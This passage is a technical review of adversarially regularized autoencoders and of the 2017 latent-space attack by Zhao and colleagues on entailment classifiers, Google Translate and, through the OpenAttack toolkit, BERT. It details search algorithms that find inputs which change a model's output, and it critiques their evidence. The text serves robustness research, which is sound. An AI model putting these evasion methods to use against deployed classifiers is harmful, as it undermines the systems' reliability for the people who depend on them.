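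2. **Critic.** The critic maximises the average of C(E(x)) minus the average of C(G(s)), with its weights clipped to between −0.01 and 0.01. This step runs five times per round, so that the critic gives a reasonable estimate of the distance.
3. **Adversarial update.** The encoder and generator minimise the same difference. The generator moves its codes towards higher scores, and the encoder moves the codes of real sentences towards lower ones.

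An adversarially regularized autoencoder trains both the encoder and the generator to bring their codes closer together, whereas in an ordinary GAN the real samples stay fixed and only the generator adapts. The two sets of codes could match perfectly if every sentence had the same code, but the reconstruction step discourages this because the decoder could not then tell the sentences apart.

In all three steps, the decoder trains only on codes of real sentences, with some added noise that fades to zero during training, and never on a generated code. Whether it writes good English from G(s) depends on how closely the generator has matched the real codes, and on what the decoder outputs for codes that lie between them.

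### Why the prior is learned

An earlier design, the adversarial autoencoder, also uses a critic, but pushes the codes towards a fixed distribution such as a Gaussian. Zhao, Kim and colleagues tried this on text and got mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing the same few samples. They concluded that a fixed Gaussian was too restrictive. ARAE's generator can instead learn a distribution that fits the codes, within its capacity.

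"Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders" acknowledges a drawback, which is that the codes are much less constrained. If the generator could imitate any distribution, the critic would not push the encoder to keep its codes orderly. The method therefore relies on a small generator network with simple input, and the paper reports that this regularises the encoder considerably in practice.

### What the total-variation bound promises

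The paper also proves a result about how closely the model's sentences match real ones. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all possible sentences, of the difference between a sentence's probability under the model and its real probability. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no sentence in common. The result is:

total variation distance ≤ (2 / ln 2) × average reconstruction loss

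The argument is short. If the decoder's most probable sentence is not x, then P(x | E(x)) is at most ½, and the loss for x is at least ln 2. The share of sentences that the autoencoder gets wrong therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by ln 2. Now suppose that generated codes have exactly the same distribution as the codes of real sentences. Decoding a generated code is then like decoding the code of a random real sentence, and returns that sentence except in the share of cases where the autoencoder fails. The two distributions can't differ by more than this share. (The extra factor of 2 is unnecessary with this definition of total variation, but does no harm.)

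This justifies the general approach of reconstructing well and matching the codes, but it guarantees nothing about the trained model. The average loss on unaltered sentences was 2.19 nats, which gives a bound of 6.3, or 3.2 without the extra factor, on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The loss would have to be below 0.35 nats for the first bound to drop below 1. The proof also assumes that the codes match exactly and that the decoder finds the single most probable sentence, whereas training only reduces the mismatch and the decoder picks one word at a time. Zhao, Kim and colleagues leave measuring the effect of such approximations to future work.

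A bigger gap for an attacker is that the bound concerns which sentences the model produces and doesn't depend on which codes are neighbours. Swapping the codes of two equally common sentences, and adjusting the decoder to match, would leave the bound unchanged. A model could satisfy it perfectly even if the code for "The film was wonderful" were next to the code for an unrelated sentence about horses.

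### Variety against fluency

Zhao, Kim and colleagues compared samples using two perplexity measures, for which lower is better. Forward perplexity is that of a language model trained on real sentences and tested on generated ones. It measures fluency, but a generator that repeated one good sentence would score very well. Reverse perplexity is that of a language model trained on 100,000 generated sentences and tested on real ones. It also penalises a lack of variety, because repetitive samples are poor training material.

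| Source of sentences (SNLI) | Reverse perplexity | Forward perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 27.4 | none given |
| ARAE | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| Language model | 90.6 | 18.8 |
| Plain autoencoder | 97.3 | 87.8 |
| Autoencoder with a fixed prior | 980 | none given |

ARAE's samples were better training data than the language model's, but much less fluent. ARAE produced sentences such as "A woman is trying on a microscope" and "The Two boys in glasses are all girl". Under a model trained on real data, the language model's samples had a lower perplexity (forward perplexity) than real sentences, which scored 27.4. The samples were therefore more predictable than real English, which may be why they were less useful for training.

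Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, tested the reverse measure, on which ARAE scored 82.2, by damaging real text in known ways. The score got worse when they removed topics, dropped words or swapped words, so the measure detects several kinds of failure. But it can't detect memorisation, because a model that repeated its training set would get a perfect score. They also found that results for text GANs vary a lot with the random starting point, so they trained each model seven times, whereas the ARAE figures come without any measure of spread. In their tests, a well-tuned language model did at least as well overall as every text GAN they tried, but they did not test ARAE.

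A fixed prior can score much better than the 980. Haidar and colleagues trained an adversarial autoencoder on SNLI with normalised draws from its prior and got a reverse perplexity of 48.04, against 315.58 for their version of ARAE. The forward perplexities were closer, at 74.56 for the fixed prior and 66.70 for ARAE. Their ARAE follows a variant from *Generating Continuous Representations of Medical Texts* (2018), in which the encoder helps the critic instead of opposing it, so this isn't a direct replication. They also warn that reverse perplexities are hard to compare between models, because the vocabularies of the samples differ. On a different set of captions, people rated the fluency of the fixed-prior model's samples at 1.72 out of 5, against 2.60 for ARAE's.

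### The evidence for a smooth latent space

Zhao, Kim and colleagues concluded that ARAE "exhibits a smooth latent space". Several of their experiments are relevant to this conclusion, but they test different things.

One test checks whether similar sentences get similar codes. For each of 250 sentences, it takes 100 others within an edit distance of 5 and averages the cosine similarity of the codes. The average was considerably higher for ARAE than for a plain autoencoder, according to a graph without exact figures. However, the sentences are SNLI hypotheses, which are so short that five edits can replace more than half of one, and a single edit can add "not". A model can therefore score well by giving similar codes to sentences with overlapping wording, whatever they mean. The test also has no comparison with unrelated sentences, whose codes could be similar too if the model places all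 codes in one part of the sphere.

In another test they swapped words in a sentence k times, encoded the scrambled version, and measured the loss on the original sentence given that code:

| Loss in nats | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 1.06 | 4.51 | 6.61 | 9.14 | 9.97 |
| ARAE | 2.19 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 6.86 | 7.47 |

ARAE is worse than the plain autoencoder at copying an intact sentence but better at recovering a scrambled one, even though it was never trained on scrambled text. This is decent evidence that its code depends less on exact word order. Its recovery is still weak, however. After four swaps, its loss of 7.47 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,750 for the original sentence, compared with 1 in 21,000 for the plain autoencoder.

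In examples from Zhao, Kim and colleagues, ARAE turned "A woman sunglasses wearing" back into "A woman wearing sunglasses", but turned "Pets down the galloping street" into "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine". They point out that the output is natural but not necessarily the original sentence. The added ravine would be a problem in an attack on an entailment model, because there is none in the original sentence.

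The remaining tests of this kind change the noise vector s instead of the code. On one path between two noise vectors, "A man is passing on a bridge with the girl" was followed by "A man is passing on a bridge with the dogs". Only one noun changed, but as hypotheses about a photo, the first sentence can be true when the second is false.

They also tried editing sentences with offset vectors. They generated a million sentences and used a parser to find the subject, main verb and modifier of each. To change "sleeping" to "walking", they subtracted the average noise vector of sentences with "sleeping" as the main verb and added the average for "walking". They then sampled 100 sentences from the decoder for each edited vector and counted the edit as successful if at least one had the requested change. By this generous standard, the success rate ranged from 70% for "several" to 92% for "man".

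The examples that "Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders" selected as successes are odd. "A man in a tie is sleeping and clapping on balloons" became "A man in a tie is clapping and walking dogs". "The people shine or looks into an area" became "The dog arrives or looks into an area". Each output contains the requested word, but other words changed too. On average, only 67% to 80% of the words in the output came from the original sentence. The original sentences were also generated, so their noise vectors were known. Editing a real sentence this way would first require finding its noise vector, which ARAE alone can't do.

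"Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders" also reports two practical applications. The first was an entailment classifier trained with labels for only 28,000 SNLI pairs. It reached 62.5% accuracy when it could also learn from unlabelled sentences through ARAE, compared with 59.9% with a plain autoencoder and 57.9% with neither. The second was rewriting Yelp reviews with the opposite sentiment. The encoder was trained to hide sentiment from a classifier, and positive and negative reviews had separate decoders. Human judges found that the sentiment had changed in 74% of cases, compared with 57% for an earlier method.

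The Yelp results also suggest that a stronger adversarial loss preserves less of a review's content. As the weight on the loss rose from 0 to 1 to 10, the share of reviews with changed sentiment rose from 59.3% to 73.4% to 81.8%, but BLEU against the original fell from 37.28 to 31.15 to 20.18. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because changing the sentiment means changing words. But "it has a great atmosphere, with wonderful service" became "it has no taste, with a complete jerk", which loses the subject of the review along with the praise.

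### A less favourable comparison

In *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018), Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries. They ran ARAE both with its default settings and with settings and training time matched to their other models. They measured reconstruction with BLEU and had people rate the fluency of random samples from 1 (gibberish) to 5.

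| Model | Fluency of random samples | Reconstruction BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | 4.42 | none |
| VAE | 3.46 | 10.27 |
| Plain autoencoder on a sphere, constant noise | 3.07 | 37.56 |
| Adversarial autoencoder on a sphere, constant noise | 2.83 | 35.19 |
| Language model | 2.69 | none |
| ARAE, default settings | 2.08 | 18.38 |
| ARAE, matched settings | 1.68 | 72.21 |

With matched settings, ARAE had the best reconstruction scores on most measures, but its random samples were close to gibberish ("A mobile pig is facing revamp Project Nat out He"). It also lost its advantage in variety. On a measure equivalent to reverse perplexity, where lower is better, ARAE scored 80.48 with matched settings and 99.67 with the defaults, while the language model scored 78.50. Cífka and colleagues suggest that news may be harder than photo captions, or that the model is very sensitive to its settings.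 Zhao, Kim and colleagues agree that the model is sensitive and cite this comparison in their paper.

The plain autoencoder in the third row matched or beat ARAE without a critic. Its codes lie on a sphere, and it adds noise to them throughout training, so the decoder is trained on slightly wrong codes. ARAE's codes also lie on a sphere, but its noise fades to zero. When Cífka and colleagues let the noise fade in their plain autoencoder and also removed dropout, fluency fell to 1.85. Constant noise may therefore do more than a critic to make the space between codes usable, though ARAE was never trained with constant noise in this comparison.

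An attack depends on what the decoder produces near the encoding of the original input, which neither column of the table measures directly. Good reconstruction helps at the starting point, but random samples are only a rough guide to the outputs around it. Later work tested these neighbourhoods directly.

### Learned priors in newer models

Text models still use learned priors, now usually with a diffusion model in place of the GAN. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a code remains. *DiLaDiff* (2026) argues, much as ARAE did, that a learned prior can capture dependencies within the code that a fixed normal distribution can't.

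*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder, decoder and diffusion model together, which creates a familiar conflict. The reconstruction loss pushes codes apart, while the diffusion loss shrinks them because small codes are easy to predict. When both losses were active from the start, the generated text had a perplexity of 403. Phasing in the diffusion loss's effect on the encoder over 50,000 steps reduced this to 117.

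Noise in the decoder's input was again important. Perplexity was 702 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and 66 at 3.0, compared with 26 for real text. At 4.0 it fell to 38, but only because the output had collapsed into repetition. The usual word-by-word reconstruction loss, which ARAE uses, also made the space less smooth. With noise, the decoder can recover exact words only if the codes are well separated. Training it to recover a pretrained model's internal representation of the text instead allows the codes of similar texts to stay close together.

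Smoothness here means that points between two codes decode to text with low perplexity. *Cosmos* (2025) uses the same kind of test and notes that broad regions of such a space contain vectors that were never assigned any text. Low perplexity on this test means that the decoded text is fluent, but its subject could still change at every step.

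## Search with a generator and an inverter, 2017–2018

ARAE can turn any noise vector into a sentence, but an attacker starts with a sentence and needs to find its noise vector. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues added a network that finds this vector. They used the resulting attack against three textual entailment classifiers, Google Translate, and several image classifiers.

They argued that earlier adversarial examples explain little about a classifier's behaviour, because a classifier in ordinary use would hardly ever receive an image covered in carefully computed noise. They illustrated the alternative with artificial data that lie along a curve and a classifier whose output changes at a horizontal line. From a point x below the line, the nearest point above the line is straight up, where no data ever occur. A search among noise vectors instead moves along the curve and crosses the line at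 a point that real data could occupy. With text, they hoped the search would move from one natural sentence to another.

### Why a GAN needs an inverter

Nothing in a GAN's training maps a given sample back to a noise vector. It is possible to look for a suitable noise vector separately for each input, by trial and error or by following gradients. Zhao and colleagues instead trained an inverter I to produce one in a single pass. For images, where the generator's output is the image itself, the inverter minimises

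average over real x of ‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ × average over noise s of ‖I(G(s)) − s‖

The first term penalises any difference between a real image and the image recovered when the inverter maps it to a noise vector and the generator maps that vector back. The second penalises any difference between a noise vector and the vector recovered when the generator turns it into an image and the inverter maps that image back. The weight λ balances the two terms.

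For text, the generator's output is a code, so the inverter works on codes:

average over real x of ‖G(I(E(x))) − E(x)‖ + average over noise s of JSD(s, I(G(s)))

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. If it compares the recovered vectors with the noise samples as two groups, an inverter could satisfy the second term by returning the right vectors in the wrong order. Only the first term would then tie each sentence to its own noise vector.

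### One sentence through the networks

Zhao and colleagues trained the text system on SNLI sentences of up to 10 words. They replaced ARAE's LSTM encoder with a four-layer convolutional one, which gave more coherent sentences, and kept an LSTM as the decoder. They trained the autoencoder, generator and critic first and the inverter afterwards. One of their example sentences, "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", goes through the following steps:

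1. The encoder turns the sentence into a code z of 300 numbers.
2. The inverter turns z into a noise vector s′ = I(z) of 100 numbers.
3. The attacker adds a short random vector, which gives s̃.
4. The generator turns s̃ into a new 300-number code, G(s̃).
5. The decoder writes a sentence from the new code, such as "A man is playing an acoustic guitar".
6. The attacker sends this sentence to the target model and compares the output with the output for the original.

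Ideally, an attacker who skipped the third step would get the original sentence back. This requires the decoder to undo the encoder and the generator to undo the inverter, and errors in either stage move the starting point of the search. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the whole path returns the original sentence. In the examples they print, all five perturbed versions of the guitar sentence drop "on stage", and all five versions of "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach" drop the beach. The random steps may have removed these details, or the details may already have been missing before the search began.

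The search never tests the reconstruction separately, so a reconstruction error can be mistaken for a weakness of the target model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate inverter starts the search in the wrong neighbourhood. They found that adjusting s′ separately for each input, while keeping the GAN fixed, could improve the results further.

### Iterative stochastic search

The simpler of their two search methods searches outwards from s′ in thin shells. It draws N random vectors with lengths between r and r + Δr, adds each to s′, decodes the results and sends them to the target model. If no output differs from f(x), it increases r by Δr and tries again. Otherwise it returns the successful sentence whose vector is closest to s′. For text, Zhao and colleagues used N = 100 and Δr = 0.01.

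Suppose the first success occurs at a distance of 0.475. The search tries distances from 0 to 0.01, then 0.01 to 0.02, and so on, until it succeeds in the 48th shell, from 0.47 to 0.48. By then the attack has sent 4,800 sentences to the target model. Images take more queries, because Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 samples per shell. At that rate, reaching a distance of 1.61, the average for one of their digit classifiers, would take about 800,000 queries for a single image.

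### Hybrid shrinking search

The faster method starts with a wide range and narrows it, sampling vectors at distances between a lower limit l and an upper limit r. After a success, r drops to the distance of the closest successful vector and l returns to 0. After a failure, l moves halfway to r. Once the gap is smaller than Δr, a fine search steps inwards from r in shells of width Δr, and ends after a set number of consecutive shells without a success.

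The invented run below starts with an upper limit of 1, uses 100 samples per round, and stops after three empty shells:

| Round | Distances searched | Closest success | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.80 | r falls to 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.48 | r falls to 0.48 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.48 | none | l rises to 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.24 to 0.48 | none | l rises to 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 0.48 | none | l rises to 0.42 |
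| 6 | 0.42 to 0.48 | none | l rises to 0.45 |
| 7 | 0.45 to 0.48 | none | l rises to 0.465 |
| 8 | 0.465 to 0.48 | none | l rises to 0.4725, and the fine search begins |
| 9 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 0.475 | r falls to 0.475 |
| 10 | 0.465 to 0.475 | none | first empty shell |
| 11 | 0.455 to 0.465 | none | second empty shell |
| 12 | 0.445 to 0.455 | none | third empty shell, and the search ends |

The search missed the success at 0.475 in round 8 and found it in round 9, which is possible because each round draws new random vectors. The run takes 1,200 queries instead of 4,800. Zhao and colleagues report the same fourfold speedup in practice, with similar adversarial examples. The saving depends on the distance. At 0.12, the outward search needs only about 12 shells, so the hybrid search would save little or nothing.

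### What the guarantee covers

Zhao and colleagues write that the iterative search "is always guaranteed to find an adversary". This is because the radius has no upper limit and keeps growing until some decoded sentence gets a different output. When the radius is large enough, the added vector is so much larger than s′ that the decoded sentence has nothing to do with the original. An entailment classifier should give many of these unrelated hypotheses a different label. The search is therefore certain to succeed even against a classifier that makes no mistakes, provided the generator can produce hypotheses with different correct labels.

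The search fails only against a useless classifier that gives every input the same label, in which case the loop would run forever.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the faster method, which needs an initial upper limit. If no sampled vector within that limit changes the output, the search ends without a result.

Zhao and colleagues add that the adversary they find gives an upper bound on the distance to the closest one. The bound is correct but can be loose. Suppose the output changes at a flat boundary a distance d from s′. In 100 dimensions, a random step of length r typically moves about r/10 towards or away from the boundary, and the best of 100 such steps moves about r/4 towards it, so the search would usually have to reach a radius of three or four times d to cross it.

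In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) followed gradients through the generator and the classifier instead of sampling at random. On photographs, the changes they found looked smaller than those from the 2017 attack. Their method needs access to the classifier's internals and a generator whose output varies continuously, so it can't simply replace random search on text.

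### Did the correct label change?

Zhao and colleagues tested three entailment classifiers. The simplest averages the word vectors in each sentence and adds a single layer on top. The second reads each sentence with an LSTM. The third, TreeLSTM, also uses the sentence's grammatical structure and was among the best classifiers for the task at the time.

Zhao and colleagues print adversarial hypotheses for two premises. In the first, a man in blue jean shorts is grilling, and the original hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog", a contradiction. In the second, a man walks among large trees, and the original hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", which is neutral. The table gives their decoded sentences and the changes in output. The last column applies the SNLI rules to the new sentences, which they did not do.

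| Classifier | Decoded hypothesis | Change in output | Correct label for the new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | The man is walking by the dog | contradiction to entailment | contradiction |
| LSTM | The person is walking a dog | contradiction to entailment | contradiction |
| TreeLSTM | A man is winning a race | contradiction to neutral | probably contradiction |
| Word average | The man is lost at the woods | contradiction to neutral | neutral |
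| LSTM | The man is crying in the woods | neutral to contradiction | neutral |
| TreeLSTM | The man is lost in a bed | neutral to contradiction | contradiction |

Both LSTM examples are real errors, because grilling does not entail walking a dog, and a man among trees might well be crying. The word-average classifier's first example is also an error, because grilling does not entail walking by a dog.

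"A man is winning a race" shares almost nothing with "The man is walking his dog", but the correct label is probably the same, since a man at a grill is not winning a race either. Neutral would be defensible if "a man" could be someone other than the man at the grill. At most, the example shows that TreeLSTM misclassified an entirely different sentence, not that it failed on a rewording of the original.

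"The man is lost in a bed" is a clear failure of the attack. Someone walking among trees is not in a bed, so the correct label has changed to contradiction and TreeLSTM's new output is right.

The fourth row is also odd because, as printed, the word-average classifier was wrong about the original hypothesis and right about the new one, so the attack corrected an error. The two labels may be swapped in the original table, but the search would accept either case because it only requires the output to change.

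Zhao and colleagues give the guitar and beach sentences as examples of perturbation, without a premise or a target model, so the sentences have no correct label. With the premise "A man is playing an electric guitar on stage", the original sentence is an entailment. "A man is playing an electric guitar" would keep that label, while "acoustic guitar" and "accordion" would both become contradictions. With the vaguer premise "A musician is performing", all three would be neutral. "A man is playing with an elephant" would be hard to reconcile with either premise. Whether a change of wording preserves the correct label therefore depends on the premise, but the autoencoder, generator and inverter process only the hypothesis.

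### Probing Google Translate

A translation system has no class label to change, so Zhao and colleagues counted a search as successful if the German translation passed a test, called a probing function. They ran their experiments on Google Translate as it stood on 15 October 2017, with the same generator and inverter.

In one probe, Zhao and colleagues searched for English sentences whose German translation contained the verb "stehen" (to stand). The search changed "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk" to "A man and woman stand on the bench", whose translation contained "stehen". They acknowledge that this is a correct translation of a different sentence, and suggest that such pairs could help people learn a language.

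The other probe looked for dropped verbs. It passed only if the new English sentence contained two given verbs and the translation contained just one of them. The examples include:

- "People sitting in a living room eating" came out with the eating fused into a noun, "Wohnzimmeressen", which would mean something like a living-room meal.
- "A man walking down a street playing" became a man playing along a street, without the walking.
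- "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" became "Sie kocht für eine Hochzeit", or "She cooks for a wedding".

The original sentences were quite different; the last was "She is cooking food while wearing a dress". This matters much less than in the entailment attack, because the probe compares the translation with the new English sentence. The wedding mistranslation is an error whatever sentence the search started from, so these examples are the paper's most convincing evidence that the method can find real faults.

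These are still only a few selected examples, and some of the English is strange enough to trouble a human translator, such as "A man is laughing walking down the ground". Zhao and colleagues conclude that Google's system often drops English verbs ending in "-ing" when they act as gerunds, but they don't report how often this happens, either in these sentences or in ordinary ones with the same structure.

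### Latent distance as a robustness score

Zhao and colleagues also proposed using the attack to compare classifiers. If a classifier is robust, the search should have to go further from s′ before its output changes. They measured this distance for 1,260 SNLI sentences with the hybrid search, and counted how often each classifier needed the largest step of the three:

| Classifier | Average latent distance | Share of sentences with the largest distance | Test accuracy |
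|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | 0.12 | 15% | 62.04% |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 18% | 69.60% |
| TreeLSTM | 0.26 | 66% | 89.04% |

The classifiers rank in the same order by distance and by accuracy, and a statistical test found that the differences between them were unlikely to be due to chance. Handwritten digits gave a similar result. A random forest with 90.45% accuracy had an average distance of 1.24, and LeNet, a neural network with 98.71% accuracy, had 1.61. Zhao and colleagues then trained 80 more digit classifiers, varying their size and the amount of training data, and again found that accuracy and distance rose together. They concluded that the score could evaluate a classifier without labelled data.

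The results also have an explanation less favorable to the attack. An accurate classifier changes its output only when the correct label changes, so a search against it has to continue until it finds a sentence with a different correct label. Let a be the distance to the nearest sentence on which the classifier wrongly changes its output, and b the distance to the nearest sentence on which it rightly does so. An ideal search returns the smaller of a and b. As a classifier improves, a grows and the score increasingly reflects b, which is largely a property of the generator and the task. The 0.26 for TreeLSTM may therefore partly measure how far one has to move in this latent space before a hypothesis's correct label changes.

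On this reading, the score can still be useful for ranking classifiers by accuracy. But it can badly overrate a classifier that overlooks real changes of meaning, because these errors, which Tramèr and colleagues call invariance errors, also increase the distance. A classifier that always answers "contradiction" would get an infinite score, with an accuracy of about one third on SNLI's balanced labels.

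Buzhinsky and colleagues provide some evidence about what distance in latent space measures, although only for images. They trained a separate generator for each class so that moving through the latent space should not change the correct label. They then compared latent distances with accuracy and with conventional robustness, which is the size of the pixel changes a classifier can withstand.

For photographs of faces and scenes, latent distance was associated with accuracy but not with conventional robustness. On faces, a classifier trained on noisy images withstood pixel changes about 3.5 times as large as an ordinary classifier could, but its average latent distance was slightly smaller (0.0957 against 0.0972), as was its accuracy (96.8% against 97.5%). On handwritten digits, however, latent distance was associated with conventional robustness.

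Because each generator was specific to one class, changed labels do not obviously explain the link between latent distance and accuracy here. Buzhinsky and colleagues speculate that accuracy measures errors on random natural examples, while latent distance measures errors on the worst natural examples nearby. Their results support a version of the claim that latent distance reflects accuracy, but also show that latent distance is a poor substitute for robustness in the usual sense.

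### The pilot study

Zhao and colleagues asked a small group of people about adversarial hypotheses for 20 SNLI pairs. For each pair, one hypothesis came from an attack on the LSTM and one from an attack on TreeLSTM, and each question received four responses.

| Share of responses | Attack on the LSTM | Attack on TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Found the new sentence grammatical | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Found its meaning or wording similar to the original's | 0.81 | 0.58 |

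If four people judged every sentence, each figure is based on 80 responses. The gap of 0.08 in grammaticality could easily be due to chance. The gap of 0.23 in similarity is less likely to be, even though repeated judgements of the same 20 sentences are not independent.

Zhao and colleagues took the similarity result as confirmation that more accurate classifiers require more substantial changes, but it fits the alternative explanation just as well. In about four in ten responses for the best classifier, people did not judge the new sentence similar to the original, and the correct label is most likely to have changed in these cases. The study can't distinguish between the explanations because the researchers did not ask people for the correct label. In later studies of attack quality, researchers asked more specific questions about meaning.

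The digit study was similar in size, with 20 images and 13 responses per question. Participants thought 88% of the adversarial digits made to fool the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made to fool LeNet. When they compared latent-space and standard gradient-based attacks on LeNet, they judged the latent-space changes more natural 78% of the time. This supports the claim that a generator gives more natural adversarial images, but an image can look handwritten and still show the wrong digit, such as a "3" turned into a well-formed "8".

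### How short a step of 0.26 is

Distances such as 0.12 and 0.26 are easier to interpret when compared with the length of the noise vectors. Each of the 100 numbers in a standard Gaussian vector has an average square of 1, so the average squared length is 100 and the typical length is about √100 = 10. Buzhinsky and colleagues note that the lengths of such vectors concentrate around this value when there are many dimensions. Two independent vectors are typically √200, or about 14, apart.

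A step of 0.26, the average length of steps against TreeLSTM, would then be 2.6% of a typical vector's length and less than 2% of the distance between two random vectors. Yet steps against TreeLSTM produced sentences such as "A man is winning a race". If the scale is right, sentences with unrelated meanings can be very close together in this latent space, and a small latent distance is weak evidence that an attack has preserved meaning.

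The comparison assumes that the inverter's outputs follow the same Gaussian distribution as the noise used in training. The second term of the inverter's loss encourages this for generated codes, but the codes of real sentences may differ. Zhao and colleagues don't report the lengths of the inverted vectors. If the typical length were 1 instead of 10, a step of 0.26 would be about a quarter of it. A poor reconstruction could also make short steps look more destructive than they are, because part of the change in meaning would have happened before the search began.

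### The assumption and the reply

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on "an implicit assumption" that generated samples stay in the same class if the perturbation is small enough. They accept that samples can look as if they belong to a different class when the perturbation is large.

One of their two replies is that gradient-based attacks on images have the same problem, since enough noise can also make an image look like something else. This is true, but an attacker who adds noise to pixels usually fixes the maximum amount in advance, and can choose one that people hardly notice. The latent search has no such limit and stops only when the output changes. Setting a maximum latent distance would make the two attacks more comparable, but the search would no longer be guaranteed to change the output. The limit would help only if people had first checked that sentences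 within it keep their correct label.

The other reply is that the class does change in some cases, but the classifiers in those cases required much larger changes, so the distance is useful for evaluating them. This is largely a concession to the alternative explanation. It is a reasonable defence of using the score to rank classifiers by accuracy, but it doesn't justify calling every returned sentence an adversarial example.

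Another option is to fix the class before searching. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) did this for images with a GAN that takes the desired class as an extra input. They searched the latent space for images that were likely under the generator for that class but that the target classifier got wrong. The attack needs no original image or inverter, but it depends on the generator producing the requested class. Entailment is harder because the label belongs to a pair of sentences. A generator would have to take the premise and the desired label as inputs and reliably produce a hypothesis that fits both, which is close to solving the entailment task.

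### The attack in a later toolkit

Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) include the attack, under the name "GAN", in the toolkit they describe in *OpenAttack*. They ran it against BERT, a pretrained language model, on a standard set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The table compares it with TextFooler, an attack that swaps individual words. Semantic similarity here is the similarity between sentence vectors from a separate encoder.

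| Measure | GAN | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 41% | 90% |
| Semantic similarity to the original | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Perplexity | 512 | 621 |
| Average queries to the target model | 2 | 130.5 |

The GAN attack succeeded less often and lost far more of the meaning, although its sentences were slightly more fluent by perplexity. But two queries per sentence are too few for either search method, and the OpenAttack source code suggests why there were so few. For film reviews, the default setting, the code passes the sentence through the autoencoder once with added noise and checks whether the output changes. It does not use the inverter or the generator, and it contains the programmer's comment "Something maybe wrong here".

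The 41% therefore probably measures how often a single noisy reconstruction changes BERT's label. With two labels, replacing each review with an unrelated one would change the label about half the time. The result is poor evidence for or against Zhao and colleagues' search.

The code does include a search for SNLI, but a coarser one. It draws 10 vectors per round, with each coordinate between −0.05 and 0.05, and doubles this range after every failed round. It stops after six failures, so this version may not find an adversarial example. If the noise has 100 dimensions, as in the original, steps in the first round are typically 0.29 long, already more than the average distance for TreeLSTM. By the sixth round the typical length is 9.2, nearly that of a Gaussian noise vector, and the decoded hypothesis may not resemble the original hypothesis at all.

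## Whether similar sentences get nearby codes, 2019–2020

Latent-space attacks rely on the assumption that nearby codes belong to similar sentences. The total-variation bound for ARAE does not support this assumption, because a model can satisfy the bound with its codes shuffled. In "Educating Text Autoencoders", Shen and colleagues proved that an adversarial autoencoder can shuffle its codes without worsening its training objective, and found that trained models give unrelated sentences nearby codes. As a remedy, they proposed denoising, which deletes random words from each training sentence before encoding it and trains the decoder to restore the original.

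Denoising brings the codes of similarly worded sentences closer together, but not necessarily those of sentences with similar meanings. Text VAEs had mixed to poor results in the few later studies that bear on similarity of meaning.

### The assumptions

Shen and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the adversarial autoencoder, the fixed-prior design that ARAE modified, under three assumptions:

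- The encoder is unrestricted, so it can give any sentence any code.
- The decoder can represent any probabilities as long as they change gradually with the code. For some constant L, every sentence x and every two codes z₁ and z₂ satisfy |log P(x | z₁) − log P(x | z₂)| ≤ L‖z₁ − z₂‖. This is a Lipschitz condition.
- The codes of the training sentences are indistinguishable from random draws from the prior.

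Under the last assumption, the codes can be treated as a fixed set of points drawn in advance, so training only matches sentences to points.

The Lipschitz condition limits how fast a sentence's probability changes as the code changes, but not how much probabilities differ between sentences. So a decoder may give a grammatical sentence a far higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differs by a single word.

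### Why every pairing scores the same

The lowest achievable reconstruction loss is the same for every one-to-one pairing of sentences and codes (Theorem 1). The proof relabels the outputs of the best decoder for one pairing to suit another. If the code for "The film was wonderful" is reassigned to "The soup was cold", the new decoder gives the soup sentence all the probabilities that the old one gave the film sentence. The loss stays the same, and so do the distances between codes, so the new decoder still meets the Lipschitz condition.

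The reconstruction loss treats each sentence as an arbitrary symbol, whatever words or meaning it shares with other sentences. The adversarial loss does not encourage nearby codes for similar sentences either, because it depends only on the overall distribution of codes, which stays the same if the codes are shuffled among the sentences.

### Four sentences and four codes

Theorem 2 shows that denoising breaks the tie in a small case with two pairs of similar sentences and four available codes that also form two close pairs. The theorem holds for a range of distances.

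Suppose two of the sentences are "The film was wonderful" and "The film was really wonderful", and the other two are "The soup was cold" and "The soup was very cold". Let L = 1, and let the four codes form two close pairs, with a distance of 0.1 within each pair and 5 between codes in different pairs. Of the 24 ways to pair the sentences with the codes, 8 give the film sentences one close pair and the soup sentences the other. In the remaining 16, each close pair has one film sentence and one soup sentence.

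Without noise, the decoder should give each code's own sentence as much probability as it can. The neighbouring code is 0.1 away, so under the Lipschitz condition a sentence's probability can change by a factor of at most e^0.1, or 1.11, from one code to the other. The best decoder gives each code's own sentence a probability of 52% and its neighbour's sentence 47%. The loss is then 0.65 nats in all 24 pairings.

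The next step adds noise that, half of the time, replaces a sentence with the other sentence on the same subject. When the encoder receives "The film was wonderful", the original is equally likely to be either film sentence, so the decoder should give each a probability of 50%. If the two film sentences have neighbouring codes, the decoder should produce the same split for both codes and can do so almost perfectly. If a film sentence is next to a soup sentence, the decoder has to switch subject within a distance of 0.1, and the Lipschitz condition limits the probability of the right subject to 52.5%.

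| Arrangement | Loss without noise | Loss with noise |
|---|---|---|
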